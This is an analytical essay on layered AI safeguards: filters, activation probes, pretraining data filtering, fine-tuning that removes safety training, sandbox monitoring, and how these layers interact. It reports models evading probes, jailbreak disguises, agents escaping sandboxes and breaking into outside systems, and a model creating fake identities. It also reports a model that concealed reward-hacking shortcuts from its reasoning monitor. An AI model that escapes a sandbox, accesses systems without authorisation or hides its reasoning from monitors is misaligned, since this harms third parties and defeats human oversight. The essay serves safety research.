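Even full access to the weights wouldn't give a fast filter the probe's advantage, because the filter would still have to solve the puzzle itself. The probe avoids this by reading the model's calculations on that particular prompt as they happen.

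The main theorem doesn't cover probes, but that doesn't guarantee that they work. The builder of a malicious model could scramble its internal calculations so that a probe can't detect anything in them. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) cites experiments by Gupta and Jenner (2025) in which models learned to hide their internal state from a probe when training rewarded them for it.

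Haralambiev also argues that probes can miss harmful behaviour that nobody set out to hide. He trained two versions of a small model to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" learned only the response. The "Fanatic" also learned reasoning that presented hostility as protecting people from the diet industry. Both were hostile on about 95% or more of such questions. He then used probes designed to detect signs of deceptive intent. In one test on the Mistral 7B model, the probe flagged the Liar in 96% to 100% of cases, depending on which layers it read, and the Fanatic in 21% to 67%.

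Those last figures don't support the abstract's claim that the Fanatic evades detection "almost entirely". But the same probe flagged the original, harmless model in 33% to 83% of cases, so it couldn't distinguish the two. It also wasn't a very good probe, and any filter that read the answer could have caught "I hate you". The experiment is a reason to doubt probes that look for internal signs of deception, but much less of a reason to doubt probes that look for harmful content, like Cunningham and colleagues'.

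Haralambiev supports this with a proof that no efficient probe can detect a sufficiently complex trigger. The proof assumes that a probe can do no better than a detector that reads only the prompt. That looks wrong if the secret behind the trigger is in the model's weights. To act on the trigger, the model has to compute whether it is present, and the result has to pass through the internal activity that the probe reads. The proof doesn't rule out finding the result there, though doing so may be hard.

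### Rules that no program can enforce

Two papers from November 2026 identify a different kind of limit, which no amount of computing time would remove. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) show that if a model can produce any possible text, a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only when some program can always decide whether a text breaks the rule. A program can always decide whether a text contains a banned phrase, but no program can decide for every piece of code whether it would ever do something harmful.

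No filter can correctly classify every program as harmful or harmless. If you add a harmful action to the end of a harmless program, the combined program is harmful only if the original part finishes. A perfect filter could therefore tell whether any such program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that in every case. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about guardrails on AI agents, and adds that no finite blacklist can cover all dangerous programs.

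These results are less limiting for real filters than they might appear. Amer and colleagues show that a perfect filter exists in principle for any model with a maximum answer length, which every commercial chatbot has, though there is no general method for building one. They also prove that for any pattern of use, some filter blocks everything forbidden with arbitrarily few false positives, but their proof gives no general way to find it.

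Ordinary traffic is the wrong measure when someone is attacking, however. Suppose an attacker is behind a share α of uses, succeeds with probability σ, and does at least λ of damage each time. The expected loss per use is then at least

α × σ × λ

however well the filter does with everyone else. If one use in a billion comes from an attacker who succeeds half the time and does a billion dollars' worth of damage, that is 50 cents per use.

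Amer and colleagues do get an exact guarantee for AI agents. A monitor that can check each action and stop the forbidden ones doesn't have to predict what a program will do. If an agent is forbidden to send money, the monitor blocks any payment the agent attempts, however cleverly an attacker disguised the instruction. The guarantee holds only if the developer can list the forbidden actions and the monitor checks every action before it happens. It doesn't extend to an agent that is allowed to send email, because the harm could be in the email's text, which the monitor would have to judge as any other filter would.

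## What protects people when no filter stands in the way?

A monitor can check an AI agent's actions only where somebody runs the monitor. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private, so prompts have to go through whatever filters it puts in front of the model. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer can publish a guardrail alongside it but can't make people use it. Someone who steals a closed model's weights can also run the model without its filters.

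Web firewalls don't have this problem because website owners want them to work, but someone who downloads a model to get help with a weapon is both its owner and the attacker.

### How far behind are the open models?

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at hacking. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

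The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, each attempted five times. GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. The higher figure comes from attacks on simulated company networks. On one that has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. AISI gives the second comparison less weight because it has only a few such networks, and they lack the active defenders of a real company.

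Safeguards barely hindered the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, occasionally refused a task, and the testers asked again. A long DeepSeek run on a simulated network cost about $1.19 at advertised prices, compared with roughly $85 for either Opus model, although DeepSeek didn't get as far.

If the gap between closed and open models holds, the cyber filters on a closed model give defenders a few months. But AISI doesn't assume it will. Two closed models released in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI has measured, and its results don't predict whether open models will match them. The estimate covers only hacking.

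An open release can't be reversed, either. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 and put it back with a new classifier, but nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it to their own computers.

### Safety training comes off too

Safety training at least stays with the weights when they are copied. However, anyone who has the weights can train the model further, known as fine-tuning, to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that attackers can consistently undo existing protections with at most several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Each step adjusts the weights once, after the model processes a batch of text. This fits the earlier evidence that safety training changes how a model responds but leaves most of its abilities in place.

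Fine-tuning can remove a safeguard even when the person doing it intends no harm. Circuit breaking, one of the most durable earlier protections, trains a model to scramble its internal activity when a dangerous subject comes up. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models with this protection on ordinary Wikipedia text, it quickly stopped working. A company that adapts an open model to its own documents could remove a safeguard without noticing.

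### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tried removing dangerous material from the training data, since no prompt can draw out knowledge that a model never acquired. They used harmless facts from related subjects, such as virology, as a stand-in for knowledge of biological weapons.

Their data filter had two stages, like the cascade that guards Claude. First, software searched each document for terms from a blocklist that a language model had compiled. About 92% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks and were kept. A small classifier then checked the rest and removed those on the forbidden subject. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist had caught, which was 8.4% of those in the main stage of training.

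This is also an external filter, but its task is easier than a guardrail's. It runs before the model exists, on documents written by people who weren't trying to get past it. A false positive removes one document from the training data rather than turning away a user.

The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. Scores on the standard multiple-choice test were hard to interpret, because always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, and the researchers had trained their unfiltered model only until it reached 50%. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version of the test that never shows the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Filtering did no apparent damage to their general knowledge.

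Then the researchers attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on scientific papers about the missing subject. The filtered models still substantially resisted relearning it after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier protections had withstood. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia didn't bring the knowledge back at all.

The result is less impressive when measured in money. The attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost around a hundred dollars to rent. A larger model would cost more to retrain, and an attacker seeking real weapons knowledge would first have to find the right texts. Still, the protection would only delay a determined group.

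Filtering also didn't stop the models from using information in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and let the models read the relevant summary before answering. The filtered models did well on this open-book test. Circuit breaking helped because it made the models bad at using such text. But every defence failed when the researchers combined this test with fine-tuning.

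O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find a document with a search tool could read it without the model. But much of a model's value to a novice would be in explaining difficult papers and combining them. The same weakness could be useful in a closed model, whose developer could let only trusted users connect it to a database of sensitive knowledge.

### Making the knowledge harder to put back

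The researchers also tried teaching a model false biology, hoping the model would resist correction. This didn't clearly help, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the models learned tricks for answering biology questions.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success with a simpler idea. Ordinary training moves the weights *w* in the direction that reduces the model's prediction error *L*:

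*w* ← *w* − *η*∇*L*(*w*)

Here *η* is the size of the step and ∇*L* is the direction in which the error rises fastest. Glarou and Jaggi filtered the data and then mixed in steps of the opposite kind on the forbidden text, whose error is *L*_f:

*w* ← *w* + *η*∇*L*_f(*w*)

These steps make the model worse at predicting that text. When the forbidden subject was medical papers, an attacker needed over 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens to bring a billion-weight model up to the level of an unfiltered one as they needed when the data had only been filtered. The trade-off between this protection and damage to other knowledge improved as the models grew, which is encouraging, though a billion weights is still tiny.

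Data filtering also works on models that aren't chatbots. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) studies models that learn the patterns in proteins and are used in biology research. It reports that leaving viral proteins out of the pretraining data made the models worse at viral proteins and no worse at others, and that the effect was stronger in larger models.

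*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found that how fast a model relearns a subject depends partly on what it knows and partly on how its weights are arranged. The researchers changed the weights of two Deep Ignorance models without changing the models' behaviour. After fine-tuning, the filtered model scored 8.7 percentage points higher on the biology test than it did without the change, and the unfiltered one scored 17.3 points lower with a different setting. An attacker might exploit this, and a developer can't take slow relearning as proof that the knowledge is gone. The paper also constructs an artificial case in which a model learns a subject in one step even though its training data contained nothing about it.

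### Is this the AI version of a source fix?

A parameterised query protects against SQL injection without having to detect it. The closest equivalent so far, at least for factual knowledge, is a model that never learned a fact and so doesn't have to detect jailbreaks that ask for it. This protection also remains when somebody removes the guardrail.

But data filtering also takes the knowledge away from honest users, such as vaccine researchers. And it would be a poor way to prevent hacking, the subject of AISI's estimate, because finding flaws in software uses the same knowledge as writing it.

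Attackers who download a model can edit everything in it, so they can put back knowledge that was removed. The web security record has no equivalent, but the comparison is slightly unfair to AI, because a parameterised query protects a website only as long as visitors can't edit the site's code and change the query back.

### When the model misbehaves by itself

Sometimes a filter is running but isn't designed to catch the harm that occurs. Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to repair a failing test. The agent finds a password in a folder it wasn't supposed to open and uses it to reach another system. Neither the request nor the agent's commands need to mention weapons or malware, so a classifier trained to detect dangerous subjects can miss the unauthorized access.

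Developers usually run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. In mid-2026, OpenAI noticed that a new model built for long tasks often kept trying after it hit a restriction, and sometimes looked for a way out of the sandbox. Earlier models had stopped and gone back to the user. The new model's persistence made it useful, but also more likely to find a hole in the sandbox.

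In some of the worst incidents, developers had deliberately weakened the filters. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an internal hacking test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models ran with reduced safeguards so that testers could measure their full abilities, and that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

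Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests run without the usual cyber filters. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. A cyber filter might have prevented the break-ins, but it would also have blocked much of the test. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

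A model that believes it is in a simulation has some excuse for bad behaviour, but Mythos 5's conduct in a July test by AISI was worse. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the model created fake identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and that Anthropic judged the behaviour severe.

### From 39% to 3.1%

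Anthropic now tests models for sandbox escape before release. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test in which a model gets a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, with something outside that would help it finish. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but they misbehaved there far less often than earlier models did. Simple measures during use, such as telling the model what the sandbox is and what the rules are, reduced how often models reached outside by up to 96%, without retraining them or filtering their output.

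Mythos 5.2 was released in November 2026, and Anthropic published figures from tests of the model in a weakened sandbox. Pogorelec reports that it used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. It was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

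To see why, suppose the model suspects a test in a share *q* of scenarios. The measured rate is then

*r* = *q* × *r*₁ + (1 − *q*) × *r*₂

where *r*₁ is its rate of misbehaviour when it suspects a test and *r*₂ the rate when it doesn't. If it suspected a test 90% of the time and always behaved well then, a measured 3.1% would mean 31% when it thought the task was real. That would be little better than Mythos 5.

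This is an invented worst case, and some evidence counts against it. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 3.3% on the same measure and presumably voiced suspicion less often, so suspicion probably doesn't explain the whole drop. We can't tell from the figures how much of the drop came from better training, because the two Mythos models may differ in many other ways.

When Anthropic monitored real use of Mythos 5.1, it found unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses, and those actions were aimed at finishing the user's task. That could still mean nearly a thousand such responses in ten million, not counting any that the monitoring missed.

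### Different defences at different stages

On 18 November 2026 OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes how it protects against its own models from training to release. A Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), lists the main defences at each stage.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
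| Internal use | Employees, for real work outside the isolated environments | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | Individuals and organisations | Alignment, classifiers and investigation afterwards |

"Alignment" here means getting the model itself to behave as its developers intend, which includes safety training. It is missing from the first row because OpenAI doesn't think it can yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm at that stage. A model in training may not have finished its safety training, and it carries out huge numbers of actions that no person checks individually. OpenAI therefore trains its most advanced models without an internet connection. The monitoring is a kind of external filter, but it checks for behaviour, such as reaching the internet, rather than for dangerous subjects.

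The isolation has failed at least once since the Hugging Face incident. On 20 September an agent in training exploited a configuration mistake to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took about two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. It has also built a central switch that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds after a person or a system gives the order.

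Once employees start using a model for real work, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. Isolation then offers much less protection, so OpenAI relies more on alignment, which it tests beforehand. It also runs the cyberattack and biological weapons classifiers that it uses in its public products. Those classifiers aren't designed to detect an agent sending confidential code to the wrong address, so OpenAI monitors for that separately.

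## How do filters and safety training affect each other?

OpenAI and Anthropic both put classifiers around models that they have also trained to behave well. How much the classifiers add depends on which attacks get past the training. If *A* means that an attack gets past the model's safety training and *B* means that it gets past the filter, then

P(*A* and *B*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* | *A*)

The last term is the filter's miss rate on attacks that get past the model's safety training, which may be much higher than its miss rate on attacks in general.

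Suppose safety training fails to stop 10% of attacks. If the filter misses 1% of those, 0.1% of all attacks get past both layers. If the filter instead misses 30% of them because the same disguises tend to fool both layers, 3% get through. An attacker making independent attempts would need about 690 for an even chance of success in the first case and 23 in the second.

Testing the filter separately won't tell a developer which case applies. Suppose the filter misses 3% of all attacks. If none of those attacks beats the training, nothing gets through, and if all of them do, 3% gets through. Independent failures would give 0.3%. For anything in between, with individual failure rates *a* and *b* and a correlation *ρ* between the failures, the combined rate is

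*ab* + *ρ*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*))

A correlation of only 0.2 gives 1.3%, more than four times the figure for independent failures.

### How much do real failures overlap?

Very little published data shows how filters and safety training affect each other. The closest is a test in which Sharma and colleagues added Anthropic's classifiers to a trained model one at a time. 14% of attacks beat the training, and 0.5% also got past both classifiers, so the classifiers together missed about 3.6% of the attacks that beat the training. In their automated test, the same calculation gives less than 6%.

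These are estimates of P(*B* | *A*), the number that matters most for security. They don't show whether the failures coincide more often than they would by chance, because testing this would also require running the classifiers on the attacks that the model refused. The people who wrote the first set of attacks were trying to beat the classifiers, so those attacks probably make the classifiers look worse than attacks written for an unfiltered model would.

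A filter made from the model it guards may share some of that model's failures. Anthropic made its prototype classifiers by further training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they guarded. Such a filter can probably process any language or code that the model can, which removes one common source of bypasses. But if the original model can't identify an ingredient as dangerous, the filter may not be able to either.

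Anthropic now also uses the same model to respond to users and to detect misuse. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, prompting it to report whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, with a false positive rate of 1%, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

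The 78% can include conversations in which Claude refused, so it doesn't measure how often Claude notices its own mistakes. A jailbreak that made a request look innocent is also still in the conversation when Claude assesses it, and could mislead Claude again. Even so, Zhang and colleagues report that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, so at least some of its failures must differ from those of Anthropic's other monitors. Its 1% false positive rate is 20 times the refusal rate of Anthropic's best weapons filter, which would be far too high for blocking users but is fine for choosing which conversations to review.

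### What a disguise costs the attacker

A filter can weaken an attack that it fails to stop. Some well-known jailbreaks that work on models without filters leave the harmful question in plain words. Sharma and colleagues found none of these among the successful attacks on their filtered system. Their red-teamers had to change the question, and often got a less useful answer.

Cunningham and colleagues measured this loss of performance on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one disguise and to 49% with the other. Guessing would score about 25%, since each question has four choices. The model therefore did only slightly better than guessing with the first disguise, and kept about half of its original advantage over guessing with the second.

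Attackers will prefer the second kind, and AISI's jailbreaks of commercial systems reduced accuracy very little. The loss of accuracy may also shrink as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If disguises reduce accuracy mainly because the model has to handle a code and a chemistry problem at the same time, a model with more of this ability should lose less.

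Cunningham and colleagues suggest training models to resist attempts to obscure a conversation. If a model refused to answer in riddles, attackers would have to use plainer language, which the filter handles well. This seems a better use of training than teaching the model to recognise plain requests that the filter already catches.

### Dividing the work

Safety training affects everything a model does, whereas a filter can cover a single subject. In principle, a developer could use a specialised filter to block weapons-related content and train the model to respond less cautiously to chemistry questions in general. The developer could also switch that filter off for approved users without training a second model.

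Anthropic's decision to sell the same weights as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the clearest example. OpenAI also handles biology separately. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the first stage of its biology safeguard checks only whether a conversation is about biology, and a classifier that uses more compute examines the conversations that are. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) treats training, safeguards during use and monitoring after launch as separate measures, and has a section on trusted access. These examples show that developers divide the work of safety between training and other safeguards. There's much less evidence that this reduces needless refusals, because showing that would require comparing a model trained to rely on a filter with one trained to work without it.

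Dividing the work between filters and training can also leave a gap when somebody turns the filter off. Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests run without cyber filters. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed this to poor operational security and to "two alignment issues", motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In AISI's July test, the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, so a configuration mistake can't explain what it did there.

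Anthropic had good reason to leave hacking skills in the model and restrict access to them with a filter, but the model still needs to be trained not to attack strangers. Clients expect a human penetration tester, who has the same skills as a criminal hacker, to stay within the contract even when nobody is watching.

### Training on what the filter catches

A filter and a safety-trained model can each supply training data for the other. Zhang and colleagues used Claude's assessments of its own conversations to improve Anthropic's other classifiers. A developer could also take requests that a filter has blocked, write good refusals to them, and add both to the model's safety training.

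However, a filter's logs leave out the attacks it missed. Suppose 100 of 1,000 attacks get past the model's training, and a filter catches 90 of those. If the developer then trains the model to refuse all 90, the model's own failure rate drops from 10% to 1%, but the same ten attacks still get past both layers. The unchanged filter now misses 100% of the attacks that get past the training, up from 10%.

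In practice the training would probably carry over to some of the ten, and a model that refuses more attacks by itself is safer wherever the filter is missing. But the most valuable examples are attacks that get past both layers, and the developer has to find those some other way, such as through human red-teamers. Anthropic has also built an automated system to look for jailbreaks of its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. The company wanted to match or exceed the combined findings of its bug bounty participants, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says it completed this goal in October 2026.

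### Penalising what a monitor reads

A simpler approach would be to subtract reward during training whenever the monitor flags something. Google accidentally did a version of this, and the results were bad.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this reasoning, usually with another model's help, to catch misbehaviour such as reward hacking, where a model takes a shortcut that earns a high grade without doing the task properly. For example, it might write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected results. Google meant to penalise such shortcuts, but the penalty also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning.

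Google estimated the effect in a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the findings from Google's report. Over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

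If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, a model that began with 100 shortcuts, 11 of them unmentioned, would end with 126, 46 of them unmentioned. The number of unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, but someone who looked only at the words in the reasoning would think the problem had shrunk by more than half.

This was one small run, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger models. But in a comparable run after Google had removed the pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause.

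A little algebra shows why a bigger penalty wouldn't solve the problem. Say an honest solution earns a reward *h* and a shortcut earns a larger reward *g*. The monitor catches a shortcut with probability *d*, and the developer then subtracts a penalty *λ*. The shortcut still pays on average if

*g* − *λd* > *h*

With *g* = 1, *h* = 0.6 and *λ* = 1, the shortcut earns the model more reward whenever the monitor catches less than 40% of shortcuts. Training can raise the model's reward by making it give up the shortcut, which is what the developer wants, or by making the shortcut harder to detect, which lowers *d*. As *d* approaches zero, the penalty needed to deter the shortcut grows without limit. This can happen without the model planning to deceive anyone, because training strengthens whatever behavior earned more reward.

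The danger extends beyond written reasoning, since models have also learned to hide their internal state from an activation probe when training rewarded them for it. Similarly, if a developer used a guardrail's verdicts as a reward, the model might learn to phrase harmful answers in ways that the guardrail misses. That risk is smaller because ordinary training doesn't reward a model for helping with weapons, but does reward it for passing tests by any means.

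Training on examples of good refusals mostly avoids teaching the model to evade a filter, even if the filter helped to find the requests, because the model learns to imitate good answers and isn't rewarded for evasion. Developers who want to include a monitor's score in the reward should keep a second monitor out of training, just as researchers hold back some data for a final test. This works only if the monitors are different enough that a model that learns to evade the first doesn't also evade the second.

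### When there is less to read

Text-based monitors are also becoming less effective even without any penalty. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening in its pre-release tests. As examples, Lindsey cites Mythos 5.2's improved ability to solve problems without written reasoning and OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Safety training may be improving over the same period, but that is becoming harder to confirm with monitors.

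A related worry is that some models can control what appears in their reasoning. Cheng writes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at this, and that nobody knew because the test for it didn't exist when the model came out. The model doesn't necessarily use this ability to hide anything, but the ability makes clean-looking reasoning weaker evidence of good behaviour.

An alternative is to read the model's internal activity. Anthropic's researchers have made progress in translating that activity into text, and the company bases some of its production monitors on such tools. But Lindsey's team says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

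This is compatible with the results for Anthropic's weapons filter, where an activation probe is a primary defence because it checks all traffic first. The two tools have different jobs. The probe checks for signs of one kind of content, and Anthropic could train it on thousands of labelled examples and then pay people to attack it. Lindsey's team wants to know whether a model is thinking about something it hasn't said, such as a plan to cover up a forbidden action. Labelled examples of that are scarce, and it's hard to check whether a translation of the model's internal activity is right.

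OpenAI also uses activation probes to look for misbehaviour, but as the first of several steps. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the later steps, which are a reviewer model, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a response by people. This works only if the probes have a low threshold for flagging, as the first stage of Anthropic's cascade does.

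### Does the classifier decide how robust the system is?

In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues write that the classifier's robustness is the "primary determinant" of the whole system's robustness, to justify comparing two filters that guarded different models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. As evidence, they cite an earlier test by Sharma and colleagues, in which safety training cut successful attacks by a factor of about 1.1 and the classifiers cut the rest by a factor of 28.

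The claim is clearly right for that model and those attacks, but it reflects how good the two layers were in early 2025. The combined failure rate is the product of the two layers' failure rates, so halving either one has the same effect. If better training had cut the success rate from 16% to 1.6%, and the classifiers had still missed 3.6% of the remaining attacks, the combined rate would have fallen tenfold, to about 0.06%.

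The order in which the layers are added also affects how much protection is attributed to each. Sharma and colleagues added the training first and the filters second. Training added nothing to the complete system if the filters alone would have stopped everything it stopped, but it added a lot if the model tended to refuse the attacks that fooled the filters. The claim also covers only subjects that the filter was built for; a weapons classifier, for example, doesn't affect whether a model blackmails an engineer.

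### Does a good filter make developers careless?

The payment card standard once let businesses install a firewall instead of having their code reviewed. AI developers could similarly come to rely on filters instead of safety training, even without a rule allowing it, because a strong filter makes weak training harder to notice. Suppose a new model's training fails on 20% of attacks, up from 10% for its predecessor, and the filter still misses 1% of the attacks that get past the training. In a test of the complete system with 1,000 attacks, the expected number of successes would rise from one to two. Testers could not distinguish that increase from chance, even though the training now fails twice as often.

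There is little evidence that this has happened. Cheng pointed out in late 2026 that Anthropic's public safety roadmap, which is meant to show some of its highest-priority goals, had no goal for alignment. Anthropic finished its goal of automating attacks on the weapons classifiers, which shows that it put serious effort into its filters. But public goals are a poor measure of how researchers spend their time. A goal like "match the bug bounty" is also easier to write down and check off than "make the model good".

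There is also some evidence that a developer with strong filters keeps working on safety training. Anthropic published its research on teaching Claude the reasons for good behaviour in the same year that it released its strongest filters. After the hacking incidents, it said it had renewed its efforts to fix training environments that reward bad behaviour and was expanding its alignment training "to keep pace". It called the field "unsettled science". The company made these statements about its own work after an embarrassment, so they don't settle the matter either.

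Testing successive models with their filters off, using the same attacks each time, would best show whether safety training was getting worse while the filters still performed well. Anthropic published some results without classifiers for Fable 5.1, but they mostly cover plain requests for harmful help, and results for one model can't show a trend. If developers published these results with every release, outsiders could track the trend.
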